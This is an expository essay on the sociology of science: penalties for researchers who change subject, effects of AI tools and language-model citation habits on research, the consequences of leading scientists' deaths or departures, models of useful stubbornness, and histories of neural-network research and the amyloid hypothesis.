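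pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here *a* lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and *b* lists the same for the earlier work. The score is 0 if both cite the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no journals in common. Suppose a biologist used to take half of her references from a muscle journal and half from a genetics journal. If her new paper takes half from the genetics journal and half from a computing journal, her pivot is 0.5.

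The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their papers had. About 7 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most-cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with about 2 per cent of those furthest away. This penalty has grown over the past five decades, and it also affected scientists who switched to COVID-19 research. Researchers often change subject when their old work is going badly, which could lower their citations whether or not they moved. The pandemic result is useful because it gave scientists a reason to switch that was unrelated to how their own projects were going.

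Journals are an imperfect guide to subjects. A biologist who switches from one muscle disease to another may keep citing the same journals, so the measure would hardly register the move. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of the working paper, raises concerns about its use of journals rather than fields. It also suggests that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the penalty.

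### Lost expertise or a hostile audience?

Researchers who change subject may do worse work because they know less about the new subject, which calls for training or better-informed collaborators. They may also do equally good work for readers who don't yet know or trust them, in which case those readers need to judge the work more fairly.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty for people applying to doctoral programmes outside their previous discipline. These applicants had little expertise or reputation to lose, so the penalty can't come entirely from giving up an established career. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation letter from someone who had published in the new discipline. This may be because admissions committees distrust strangers, or because applicants with such letters were better prepared, through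 courses or laboratory work in the new field.

Once admitted, these applicants were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to achieve exceptional publication or citation impact. This points more towards a lack of preparation than towards unfair treatment by committees, because students admitted under a higher standard should have done better than the others. But a cold reception in the department could also have led some of them to leave, so this evidence is not conclusive either.

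The deaths of star scientists suggest that expertise isn't the whole explanation. Outsiders who entered a subfield after its star died wrote a disproportionate number of highly cited papers. The death didn't give them more expertise, although it may have attracted more capable outsiders. Both causes probably matter, with expertise mattering more when researchers move far from their previous topic. A direct test would be to have specialists judge papers by newcomers and established researchers without knowing who wrote them.

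### AI tools and the choice of topics

Career rewards can also draw researchers towards the same topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Most of the period covered was before today's language models, and the common methods included older tools for finding patterns in data. FQxI's *Risky Business*, which dates the study's publication in *Nature* to January 2026, nonetheless describes these papers as written wholly or partly by AI.

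These gaps probably overstate how much AI helps a career. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues classed scientists as AI users if they had published any paper that used AI, so prolific scientists had more chances to qualify. In this study, 0.75 per cent of papers used AI. If those papers were spread at random, a scientist with 60 papers would have a 36 per cent chance of having written at least one, against 2 per cent for a scientist with three. The advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish cause.

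Hao and colleagues measured the breadth of topics by using a language model to place each paper at a point in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less of this space than equally large samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite each other, which the team interprets as many people clustering around a popular result without engaging with one another. Data availability seemed to be a major reason for the concentration, since researchers used AI most where data was plentiful.

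This is weaker evidence of narrowing than the study's title suggests. The study compares papers that share a family of methods with papers that don't, and papers that all used electron microscopes might look narrow too. AI papers were also less than 1 per cent of the total, too few to have narrowed science much by themselves. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI was on average more novel and more cited, though the results depended heavily on how researchers used it. Work that adapted AI to a field's needs was especially likely to introduce new objects of study.

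### Do language models recommend papers that are already well cited?

Language models could strengthen the Matthew effect if researchers rely on them to find papers. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports an experiment by Algaba and colleagues in which models asked for reference lists strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious publications. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT had similar preferences, but ChatGPT favoured older papers, while the models in the first study favoured recent ones. A preference for recent work would do less to protect an old paradigm, even if it still concentrated attention on a few papers.

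AI models also tend to cite the same papers when they aren't shown which ones are popular. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models from three companies random sets of 30 papers on one machine-learning topic and let them cite up to ten. The researchers provided the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names and hid the journals and citation counts. The 12 most-cited of the 120 papers received between 23 and 30 per cent of each model's citations, compared with 15.6 per cent if the model had chosen at random. Because the models largely favoured the same papers, 55 per cent of the concentration above chance remained even with the best mixture of models.

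Eight human experts given some of the same sets showed no comparable shared preference, though one expert completed 41 of the 53 tasks. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models absorbed researchers' past citation habits or simply agree on what a citable abstract looks like. Because all 120 papers had between 50 and 500 citations, the experiment doesn't show how the models would treat a field's most famous papers.

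In the example of papers A and B, the early lead faded because half of the authors read both papers and chose independently. If those authors all asked language models that recommended the same paper, their choices would no longer be independent, and that paper could take the lead even if it had started behind.

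## What does a field lose when a leading researcher goes, and is stubbornness ever useful?

When a leading scientist dies, most of those who gain never worked with them. Co-authors, students and teammates tend to lose, and several studies have measured how much. Some philosophers of science argue that a field can benefit from the stubbornness Planck complained about, because somebody has to keep working on ideas that look weak at the time.

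### Co-authors lose a source of ideas

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 elite American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. They followed 5,267 medical school researchers who had published with these stars and compared nearly all of them with similar co-authors of living stars. They counted each researcher's papers per year, giving more weight to papers in highly cited journals. After the star's death, this output fell by about 8 per cent. Output written without the star fell by about 5 per cent, so lost joint papers explain only part of the decline.

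The decline became statistically clear only three or four years after the death, and the study found no recovery. Grief would probably have caused an early decline that faded. The delay makes more sense if co-authors took a few years to use up the star's last ideas, or if they felt the loss when they next applied for a grant.

Few of these co-authors were in the middle of a project with the star. Half had written only one paper with the star, and on average the last joint paper was nine years old. Working on the same subjects mattered more. The study's coefficients imply that output fell by about 17 per cent for the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and by 6 per cent for the rest. (The text gives 12.2 per cent for the first group, but the coefficients add up to the larger figure.) Working at the same university made no clear difference. Output did not fall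 on average for co-authors who had only ever appeared with the star in the middle of an author list, and so may hardly have known them.

These co-authors might have depended on the star for money and contacts, in which case the death would mostly have moved resources from one group to another. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang looked for larger losses where the star had ties to NIH grant panels, where the star was central in the network of elite scientists, and where the co-author was a former trainee. None of these made a statistically significant difference. The test for panel membership is weak, since only about five of the 112 stars had sat on one in their last five years, and the study could not test influence over journals. When the star was among the most cited, co-authors lost about 11 per cent of their output, against 3 per cent for other co-authors, though this gap falls just short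 of the usual threshold for significance. The star's funding made little difference. On balance, the evidence suggests that co-authors' output fell more because they lost the star's ideas than because they lost the star's patronage.

Some of the loss may also reflect collaborators changing subject. In the later study of 452 deaths, their papers in the star's own subfields fell by 20.7 per cent, more than twice the fall in total output in the earlier study. The two studies differ in their samples and measures, but the gap suggests that many collaborators moved some of their work to other subfields.

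### Inventors lose a practised partner

Losing an ordinary colleague can also set back the people who worked with them. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used tax and patent records for American inventors from 1996 to 2012 to study the effects of premature deaths (4,714 in their 2015 draft). Eight years after an inventor died, the surviving co-inventors earned 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patent count was 15 per cent lower.

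Close-knit teams drove this effect. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that a collaboration becomes more valuable as its members gain experience working together, and that a survivor can't simply transfer that value to a new partner. They ruled out disruption to the firm and the loss of a more senior inventor's guidance as main causes. Among the life scientists, by contrast, those who had written ten or more papers with the star did not lose significantly more than those who had written one or two. They seem to have lost a source of ideas that a wide circle shared, rather than the close working relationship that co-inventors lost.

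### Students suffer more than colleagues

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, which included most professors. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the expulsions to measure how much professors matter to doctoral students. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, and when the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert how mathematics there was doing without Jewish influence, Hilbert replied that there was "really none any more." Berlin lost 5 of its 13, but many departments lost nobody.

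The professors who were expelled were 43 on average, seven years younger than those who stayed, so the expulsions did not remove an old guard. The dismissed professors made up 18 per cent of all professors but had produced 47 per cent of the publications when weighted by citations.

Waldinger followed all 690 students who received doctorates in mathematics from 33 German departments between 1923 and 1938. Because good students choose good departments, he compared how students' results changed at departments that lost professors with how they changed at departments that did not. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation fall in the quality of a department's professors, measured by their citations.

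| Outcome for the student | Average for all students | Effect of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | −13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | −10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | −16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | −6.3 |

These effects were large and lasted for whole careers. According to Times Higher Education, the students who suffered most had been supervised by highly cited professors. But part of the damage came from many posts staying empty for years, because the German states did not want to pay a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary at the same time. A department that could refill the post promptly should lose less.

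The professors who stayed behind seem to have lost little. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no evidence that losing department colleagues, even outstanding ones, reduced their productivity. The abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science* adds that professors' productivity did depend strongly on the quality of their co-authors. That would explain the contrast with students, since an established chemist could correspond with co-authors in other cities, while a doctoral student usually had only the people in their own department. But the study stops five years after the dismissals, and the American co-authors' losses took three or four years to show, so it could have missed slower effects.

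### When newcomers crowd out incumbents

A departure may also free jobs and attention for others. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where the collapse of the Soviet Union sent a group of very productive researchers to the United States.

Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and specialised in different subjects. For example, they published heavily on differential equations and very little on statistics. The arrivals brought knowledge that Americans lacked. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet visitor for help and learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems.

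Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted 336 Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States, where 29,392 mathematicians were already active. They compared Americans whose earlier work resembled Soviet mathematics with those whose work did not. Judging by their earlier careers, the quarter whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics should have published about 5,060 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, but they published about 4,020. Their output of papers among the most-cited 5 per cent also fell, by between 11 and 15 per cent depending on the measure of overlap.

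The émigrés' own papers roughly filled the gap. Americans and émigrés together published 9,245 papers a year, against a forecast of 9,482 for the Americans alone, and the difference is within the margin of error. The forecasts are rough, since the least exposed quarter beat theirs by 39 per cent, and paper counts don't measure the quality or variety of American mathematics. But the result suggests that adding talented people to a field may not increase its output if the number of jobs stays the same. Between 1990 and 1994, mathematics departments that award PhDs increased their full-time faculty with doctorates by only about 2 per cent. Harvard asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused.

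Most of the harm fell on young Americans. Among those with less than ten years' experience, a mathematician whose interests fully matched the Soviets' became about three times as likely to stop publishing in a given year as one whose interests did not match at all. The effect was far smaller among those with at least 20 years' experience. Planck described new ideas taking hold as older scientists leave, but in this case the new ideas arrived quickly and the mathematicians who left were mainly young.

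*Which Peers Matter?*, a later paper by Borjas and Doran (2015), examines the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union. Of 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, 1,051 emigrated. Because emigrants may choose to leave a declining subject, the study relied on the fact that Jewish mathematicians, who had long faced discrimination, had a stronger motive to go. When the share of a subject's researchers who emigrated was ten percentage points higher, those who stayed and worked on the same topics published about 7 per cent more. Losing colleagues in the same department had no consistent effect, and neither did losing an average co-author. But among the 5 per cent of mathematicians with the best co-authors, output fell by 8 per cent for every 10 per cent of their co-authors who left.

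Much of the evidence fits together if, when a researcher goes, rivals on the same topic gain room and close collaborators of the very best researchers lose something they can't replace. This also gives some support to the idea that outsiders move in after a star's death because of ordinary competition. The match is imperfect, because the gains in Soviet mathematics went to people already working on the topic, while those in American biomedicine went mostly to outsiders.

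### Death, dismissal, retirement and a new job

These studies cover only some of the ways in which a researcher can leave, and the results may not carry over to the others.

A sudden death ends a person's work, advice and influence at once, so a field probably loses more from it than from a planned departure. Scientists who are dismissed or emigrate can still contribute. Most of the mathematicians the Nazis dismissed soon left Germany, which made it extremely hard for them to keep supervising their students, but many continued their research abroad, where anyone could read it. German science therefore lost more than science as a whole. The dismissals also coincided with political terror and a shrinking student population, which makes their effects harder to separate, although comparing departments removes whatever affected all of them equally.

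Retirement is the most common kind of departure, but none of these studies measures its effects. A retiring professor can hand over projects, help choose a successor, and keep reviewing papers and giving advice for another decade. Students and co-authors should therefore lose less than they do after a death, but outsiders might also find less of an opening, because the famous researcher is still around.

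When a leading researcher changes jobs, the benefits and costs move elsewhere. In *Why Stars Matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl studied departments that hired a star. The existing staff did not become more productive overall, because gains among colleagues in related areas offset losses among the others. The departments benefited mainly by recruiting better people afterwards. A department that loses a star might therefore suffer most in its later hiring, though the study measured arrivals, and a departure may not have the opposite effect. When a researcher stays in the same post but changes subject, the topic loses its leader but students and colleagues do not. These studies don't cover that case.

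### Why a field may need people who won't give up

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn argued that resistance to a new paradigm can be useful, because scientists who give up a theory at the first sign of trouble would never find out what it can do. Those who resist work the theory out in more detail, so the failures that eventually make them abandon it are serious. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), he added that scientists share standards such as accuracy and simplicity but weigh them differently, which spreads the risk of choosing a theory. If they all applied one formula, they would all switch to a new theory at the same moment, or all reject it before anyone had developed it.

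In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher treated this as a problem of how to allocate scientists among methods. Even if one method is the best for each scientist to believe in, it may not be the one they should all work on.

Suppose ten laboratories want to find the structure of a molecule (the numbers here are invented). Method A would have a 0.6 chance of success if all ten used it and 0.55 if eight did, because the last two laboratories add little. Method B would have a 0.2 chance if two laboratories used it. If eight laboratories use A, two use B, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.45 × 0.8), or 0.64. This is higher than the 0.6 chance with all ten on A, so the field does better when two laboratories use the method that everyone agrees is less promising.

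Ten reasonable scientists who each wanted to use the better method would all choose A. Kitcher pointed out that less admirable motives can produce the better split between A and B. A laboratory that wants the credit has about a 6 per cent chance of winning it if it is one of ten using A, and a 10 per cent chance if it is one of two using B. Stubbornness would also work if two laboratories refused to believe that A was better, and their colleagues might reasonably be glad that they used B, even while thinking them wrong.

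This argument depends on diminishing returns. If A needed all ten laboratories to pay for one expensive machine, two holdouts could stop work on A. The argument also doesn't show which two methods deserve support, and most rejected ideas are rejected for good reason.

### How fast sharing can end a search too early

Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, asked what happens when scientists learn from each other's results, using stomach ulcers as an example. Some doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused ulcers, but in 1954 a large, widely read study of stomach biopsies found none, probably because its staining method did not reveal them. The study helped to stop the search for almost 30 years, as most researchers dropped the idea and concentrated on stomach acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the bacterial explanation in the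 early 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for showing that a bacterium causes most ulcers.

In Zollman's model, each researcher chooses between two methods whose success rates nobody knows, and the choice repeats over many rounds:

1. Each researcher starts with an estimate of how often each method works, held with more or less confidence.
2. Each uses the method that currently looks better to them, and records the successes and failures.
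3. Each sees their own results and those of their neighbours in a network.
4. Each updates both estimates with these results and chooses again.

The model represents confidence as past experience. A researcher who starts as if she had seen six successes in ten trials will change her mind sooner than one who starts as if he had seen 60 in 100.

If everyone wrongly thinks badly of a method, nobody uses it, no new results appear, and the mistake becomes permanent. The opposite mistake gets corrected, because people who think too well of a method keep using it and find out they were wrong.

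Another example with invented numbers shows how the network matters. Three doctors know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works 60 per cent of the time. All three doctors start as though they had seen B work in six of ten patients, and each then tries it on ten more. By bad luck, it works for three of the first doctor's patients, four of the second's and six of the third's.

If all three share everything, each now counts 19 successes in 40, or 47.5 per cent. They all switch to A and never learn the truth. Luck this bad would occur about one time in 20.

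Now suppose the first and third doctors can't see each other's results, but both exchange results with the second. The third doctor counts 16 successes in 30, or 53 per cent, and carries on with B. The second doctor has switched to A but still sees the third's results. If B keeps working for six patients in ten, the second doctor's count reaches 31 in 60 after two more rounds, and he returns to B. The first doctor then starts to see good results too, so slower communication has kept the doctors from abandoning the better treatment.

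Stubbornness can have the same effect without restricting communication. Suppose all three doctors share everything again, but the third starts with the confidence of someone who has seen B succeed 60 times in 100. After the bad round her count is 73 in 130, or 56 per cent, so she continues with B while the others give it up. They see her results and return to B two rounds later.

Zollman's simulations followed this logic. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results settled on a method faster than groups with fewer links, but more often chose the wrong one. Fully connected groups did better when researchers started with more extreme beliefs. Combining extreme beliefs with fewer links did harm, because stubborn researchers who rarely heard from each other kept disagreeing for too long. Diversity helps when it lasts until the evidence is good and then ends, which is why Zollman calls it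 transient in his title.

### How often does this happen?

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran this kind of model with a wider range of settings. Fewer links helped only where learning was hard, with few researchers, small experiments and two almost equally good methods. Otherwise, well-connected groups were about as accurate and reached their conclusions sooner. Rosenstock and her colleagues concluded that advising scientists to communicate less would be a mistake.

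For example, if each of the three doctors had treated 1,000 patients instead of ten, the chance of B looking worse than A would have been practically zero. A mistake also does less harm when the methods are more alike. In the standard simulations, the two success rates differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, so a field that picks the worse method loses very little, unless the better one would have improved with further work.

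They criticize limiting communication, which Zollman's case for stubbornness doesn't require. But their criticism weakens that case indirectly. If open sharing seldom leads a group astray, stubborn members will seldom prevent a mistake, and meanwhile they spend time on the worse method. The case for them is strongest in small fields with noisy evidence, where a single discouraging result can lead everyone to abandon a method.

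Too much stubbornness is harmful even there. In *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2015) added to this type of network a researcher whose results were biased and who never changed position. They found that the honest members could no longer settle on the truth. Holman and Bruner had industry-funded medical research in mind.

### Which kind of stubbornness helps

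In all these models, the stubborn researcher can't reject papers, turn down grant applications or decide who gets tenure, and the others are free to ignore her. Akerlof and Michaillat's model of tenure also includes people who never change their minds, but they choose their successors, and a worse paradigm can win permanently. That power largely explains why the results differ. A stubborn person can also hold power without using it against opponents, as Planck did when he printed Stark's paper.

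The benefit Kitcher described also depends on a field's stubborn members disagreeing with each other. Two holdouts among ten laboratories keep a second method in use, but ten laboratories that all stubbornly favour A provide no diversity and make it harder for anyone to test B. In an entrenched paradigm, most of the stubborn researchers are usually on the same side.

When posts are scarce, as they were for young American mathematicians in the 1990s, a professor who spends 20 years on an unpopular theory occupies a job that somebody else could have had, even if the professor does no other harm. That is easier to justify if few others are pursuing the theory and the professor publishes failures as well as successes, since other researchers can learn only from results they see.

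## Can a dominant approach lose its hold while its defenders are still active?

A few stubborn researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, when most artificial intelligence researchers had given up on them. By the end of the 1980s several thousand others had joined them, although the approach's best-known critics were still active and unconvinced. Alzheimer's research has changed less. For more than 30 years its leading idea has been that a protein fragment called beta amyloid causes the disease. Rival ideas now get funding and clinical trials, but the amyloid approach has produced the first drugs that slow the disease. The same questions apply to both fields: who held the jobs and money, what the evidence supported at the time, what changed, and whether anyone had to leave.

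### What Minsky and Papert proved

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Researchers train it on examples, adjusting the weights when its output is wrong, rather than programming it with rules. Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University developed the best-known early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Rosenblatt's training procedure was certain to find weights that worked, if any existed.

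For some simple tasks, none exist. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be 0 or 1, and it should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. It answers yes when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

The perceptron must output 1 when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than θ. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, and therefore greater than θ, so the perceptron also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, when it should output 0.

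Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of MIT, proved more general limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied perceptrons whose inputs come from detectors that each cover part of an image. To tell whether an image has an odd number of black dots, at least one detector must cover the whole image. To tell whether a shape is in one piece, the detectors must cover more and more dots as the image grows. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily.

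A network can solve the two-input problem with an extra layer containing one unit, which switches on only when both inputs are 1 and has a weight of −2. With weights of 1 on the inputs and a threshold of 0.5, the network is right in all four cases. Such networks were difficult to train because Rosenblatt's procedure gave no reliable way to adjust the weights leading into the middle units. Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to many layers was "sterile", but they did not prove that training was impossible, and they called testing their judgement an important research problem.

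### Did the book cause the decline?

Marvin Minsky said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, an early type of neural network, before 1969, and that *Perceptrons*, his book with Seymour Papert, "put a stop to those". But Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) and found that the field was already in crisis by 1965 or 1966. Before the book appeared, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to applying its methods to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had dropped neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966 and taken up robotics within symbolic AI, the rival approach, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules.

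Symbolic AI received most of the money. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) favoured it, and Olazaran cites an estimate that the agency provided about 75 per cent of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974. ARPA could give a project hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, while Rosenblatt's main funder, the Office of Naval Research, could offer $40,000 or $50,000. Military research money had already gone disproportionately to MIT and Stanford in the 1950s, according to Communications of the ACM. Minsky and Papert said they wrote *Perceptrons* partly because they thought neural networks were wasting funding and effort.

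Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. A Cornell colleague remembered Rosenblatt having hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the 1970 defence budget that required military research to have direct military relevance. The two accounts conflict about Rosenblatt's funding, but neither man blamed the book.

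Olazaran (1996) argues that people came to read *Perceptrons* as a proof against all neural networks because symbolic AI had by then acquired resources and authority. The mathematics did not justify that reading. However, Olazaran's thesis treats technical superiority only as the result of winning a dispute, never as its cause, so it leaves little room for the possibility that neural networks lost on merit.

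Some of Rosenblatt's supporters acknowledged limits to his approach. David Block, a colleague of his, conceded in a 1970 reply to Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* that work on four-layer perceptrons had been difficult. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt while at the Office of Naval Research, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. A commenter in *the perceptron controversy*, a LessWrong discussion, adds that networks need so many connections that the chips would probably have been unaffordable.

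The book may have done more to keep people from coming back. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific competing theories as evidence for their own. By then few people had the money to develop a competitor. Paul Werbos had described a way to train networks with several layers in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis, but hardly anyone took it up.

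The leading figure who died in these years was Rosenblatt, the challenger. He was killed in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday. Until his final years he worked on a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak.

### The revival of the 1980s

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, a practical way to train networks with several layers. The method works backwards through the layers from the error in the network's answer, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts every weight to reduce the error. Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, also credit better technology for simulating networks and progress in neurobiology.

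The field then grew quickly. A meeting in Snowbird, Utah, drew 160 people in April 1986, and a larger conference drew 1,500 in 1987 and 2,200 in 1988. At Snowbird, a speaker mentioned Widrow's work from 1963 while Widrow was in the audience. Nobody there knew him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself.

DARPA's funding came after researchers had already moved into the field. The agency began a study of neural networks in October 1987, with Widrow as director. The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, and DARPA approved a first programme of $33 million over 28 months. One aim was to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other methods on tasks such as speech recognition.

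Planck was right that opponents may stay unconvinced, but neural network research grew without Minsky and Papert, who were both about 60, having to leave or change their minds. In 1988 they wrote that there had been "little clear-cut change in the conceptual basis of the field". The cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn wrote that same year that nothing important had happened to answer the objections of 20 or 30 years earlier. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert website, Papert admitted that he was not a neutral observer and complained that AI researchers had taken the book he wrote with Minsky as proof that neural networks were "universally bad".

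### Who stayed and who joined

In 1990 Rappa and Debackere surveyed neural network researchers around the world and received 720 replies, a response rate of 38 per cent. They called the earliest quarter of entrants, roughly those who had started before 1984, "pioneers". Among the academics, nearly 70 per cent of the pioneers had been students when they started, compared with about 54 per cent of those who came later.

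This gives some support to the idea that new approaches depend on the young. But about 46 per cent of the later academic entrants already had their final degree when they joined. These researchers were 37 on average and had almost nine years of professional experience, so much of the growth came from established researchers changing direction. Most of the newcomers were also outsiders. According to Olazaran, an earlier report on the survey found that 34 per cent of respondents came from electrical engineering and 19 per cent from the physical sciences, but only 18 per cent from computer science. Outsiders also moved into the subfields of star biologists, but they did so after the star had died.

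The pioneers said they cared more than later entrants about the subject's intellectual appeal, and less about funding, recognition and the opinions of leading researchers. They planned to stay for more than ten years, while later entrants planned to stay for two to five. Rappa and Debackere (1995), in *An Analysis of Entry and Persistence Among Scientists in an Emerging Field*, found that early entrants were less influenced by the research community even after controlling for cohort and experience.

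Some of this difference comes from how Rappa and Debackere chose their respondents, who all had to be publishing on neural networks in 1988 or 1989. Anyone who had started in 1970 and given up in 1975 was missing, so the pioneers in the sample were bound to look persistent. The later entrants' answers are more informative. These researchers were more swayed than the pioneers by other people's successes and by leading researchers' opinions, which suggests that the social pressures that had kept people out of neural networks later helped bring them in.

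### Did ImageNet do the work of a funeral?

Neural networks lost ground again in the 1990s, when many machine-learning researchers preferred methods that were easier to train and analyse. In computer vision, researchers usually designed by hand the features a program should look for, such as edges and textures, and then trained a simpler classifier on them.

From 2010, vision researchers competed in a public contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Teams trained programs on about 1.2 million images and tested them on others whose labels the organisers kept secret. The programs sorted the images into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. The winning error rate was 28 per cent in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won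 with a neural network that had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best team.

Most entrants in the 2013 contest used neural networks. Deaths and retirements could not have changed the field that much in one year, so many of the entrants must have changed their minds. But the contest attracted people who cared about winning it, and the rest of the field may have moved more slowly.

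Minsky and Papert both lived until 2016, but 2012 is a poor test of whether a field can turn against opponents like them while they are still active. Minsky was 85, and Papert had suffered a serious brain injury in 2006. Newell, Simon and John McCarthy, another founder of symbolic AI, had died. More importantly, the approach that lost in 2012 was hand-designed features, not symbolic AI, and the vision researchers who had built their careers on those features were still at work. The 1980s are a better test for the symbolic researchers, who stayed unconvinced during a period when no single benchmark settled anything.

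The benchmark also produced new evidence, which a senior researcher's death does not. After the 2012 contest, anyone who still preferred hand-designed features had to explain an 11-point gap on images that both sides had agreed to use. The winning network took less than a week to train on two graphics cards, so other laboratories could check the result cheaply.

Benchmarks can favor one approach over another, though. Neural networks need a lot of data, and their advantage had been much less clear on the smaller image collections that vision researchers used before ImageNet. If the field had kept its old tests, researchers might have kept concluding, in good faith, that their old methods were as good as neural networks.

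### Why researchers backed amyloid

In 1906 the German doctor Alois Alzheimer found sticky plaques and tangled fibres in the brain of a woman who had died with dementia in her fifties. Scientists worked out in 1984 that the plaques consist of beta amyloid. From 1987 they found several mutations that raise amyloid levels and cause the disease before the age of 65. Mice with such a mutation developed plaques and lost their memories, and removing the amyloid partly restored their memories.

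There were also reasons for doubt. Early-onset disease accounts for only about 5 per cent of cases. In 1991 a pathologist found plaques in the brains of old people who had died without dementia, and the amount of plaque in the areas important for memory and thought did not match how impaired patients had been. Critics suspected that plaques were a by-product of the disease rather than its cause.

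### Did amyloid researchers block their rivals?

The journalist Sharon Begley made this charge in the medical news outlet *STAT* in June 2019, after more than two dozen interviews with scientists who held other views. They told her that amyloid supporters had influenced which papers top journals published, who got grants and tenure, and who spoke at conferences.

In 1991, Ruth Itzhaki of the University of Manchester found herpes virus in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. Nearly half a dozen journals rejected her paper. In 2004 she applied for an Alzheimer's Association fellowship intended for unconventional work. One of the four reviewers gave her top marks, but two dismissed the idea, and she did not get the fellowship. Rachael Neve, who had helped discover one of the amyloid mutations, said an official at the NIH told her to collaborate with amyloid researchers if she wanted more grants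 from his institute. She later left the field. Malú Tansey, who studied inflammation, moved her focus to Parkinson's disease after a senior colleague publicly dismissed her subject.

Zaven Khachaturian, who once directed Alzheimer's research at the National Institute on Aging, says in APM Reports' *Alzheimer's research* (2019) that amyloid gradually became "an infallible belief system". His criticism is harder to dismiss as a disappointed applicant's complaint. But Begley wrote that the amyloid camp was neither organised nor nefarious, and that its members sincerely thought they were backing the best route to a drug.

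These accounts are good evidence that some scientists met hostility, but they can't show how much amyloid supporters distorted the field. Several of Begley's sources had competing theories or companies, and rejected applicants don't see how many amyloid proposals the same panels turned down. A comparison of amyloid and non-amyloid proposals of similar quality, modeled on Li's study of grant panels, would be much stronger evidence than interviews.

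Estimates of amyloid's share of Alzheimer's research funding vary widely. Raymond Tesi, who runs a company developing an anti-inflammatory treatment, told Begley that in 2015 about 90 per cent of government, industry and charitable spending rested on the idea that removing amyloid would work. APM Reports (2019) similarly describes money going to one theory and leaving the alternatives unexamined. A 2022 investigation in *Science* put NIH spending on projects that mention amyloid at about $1.6 billion a year, or half its Alzheimer's budget. That figure probably overstates the hypothesis's share of NIH money that year, since a project on inflammation may also mention amyloid. It doesn't cover earlier decades or drug companies, where the share may have been higher.

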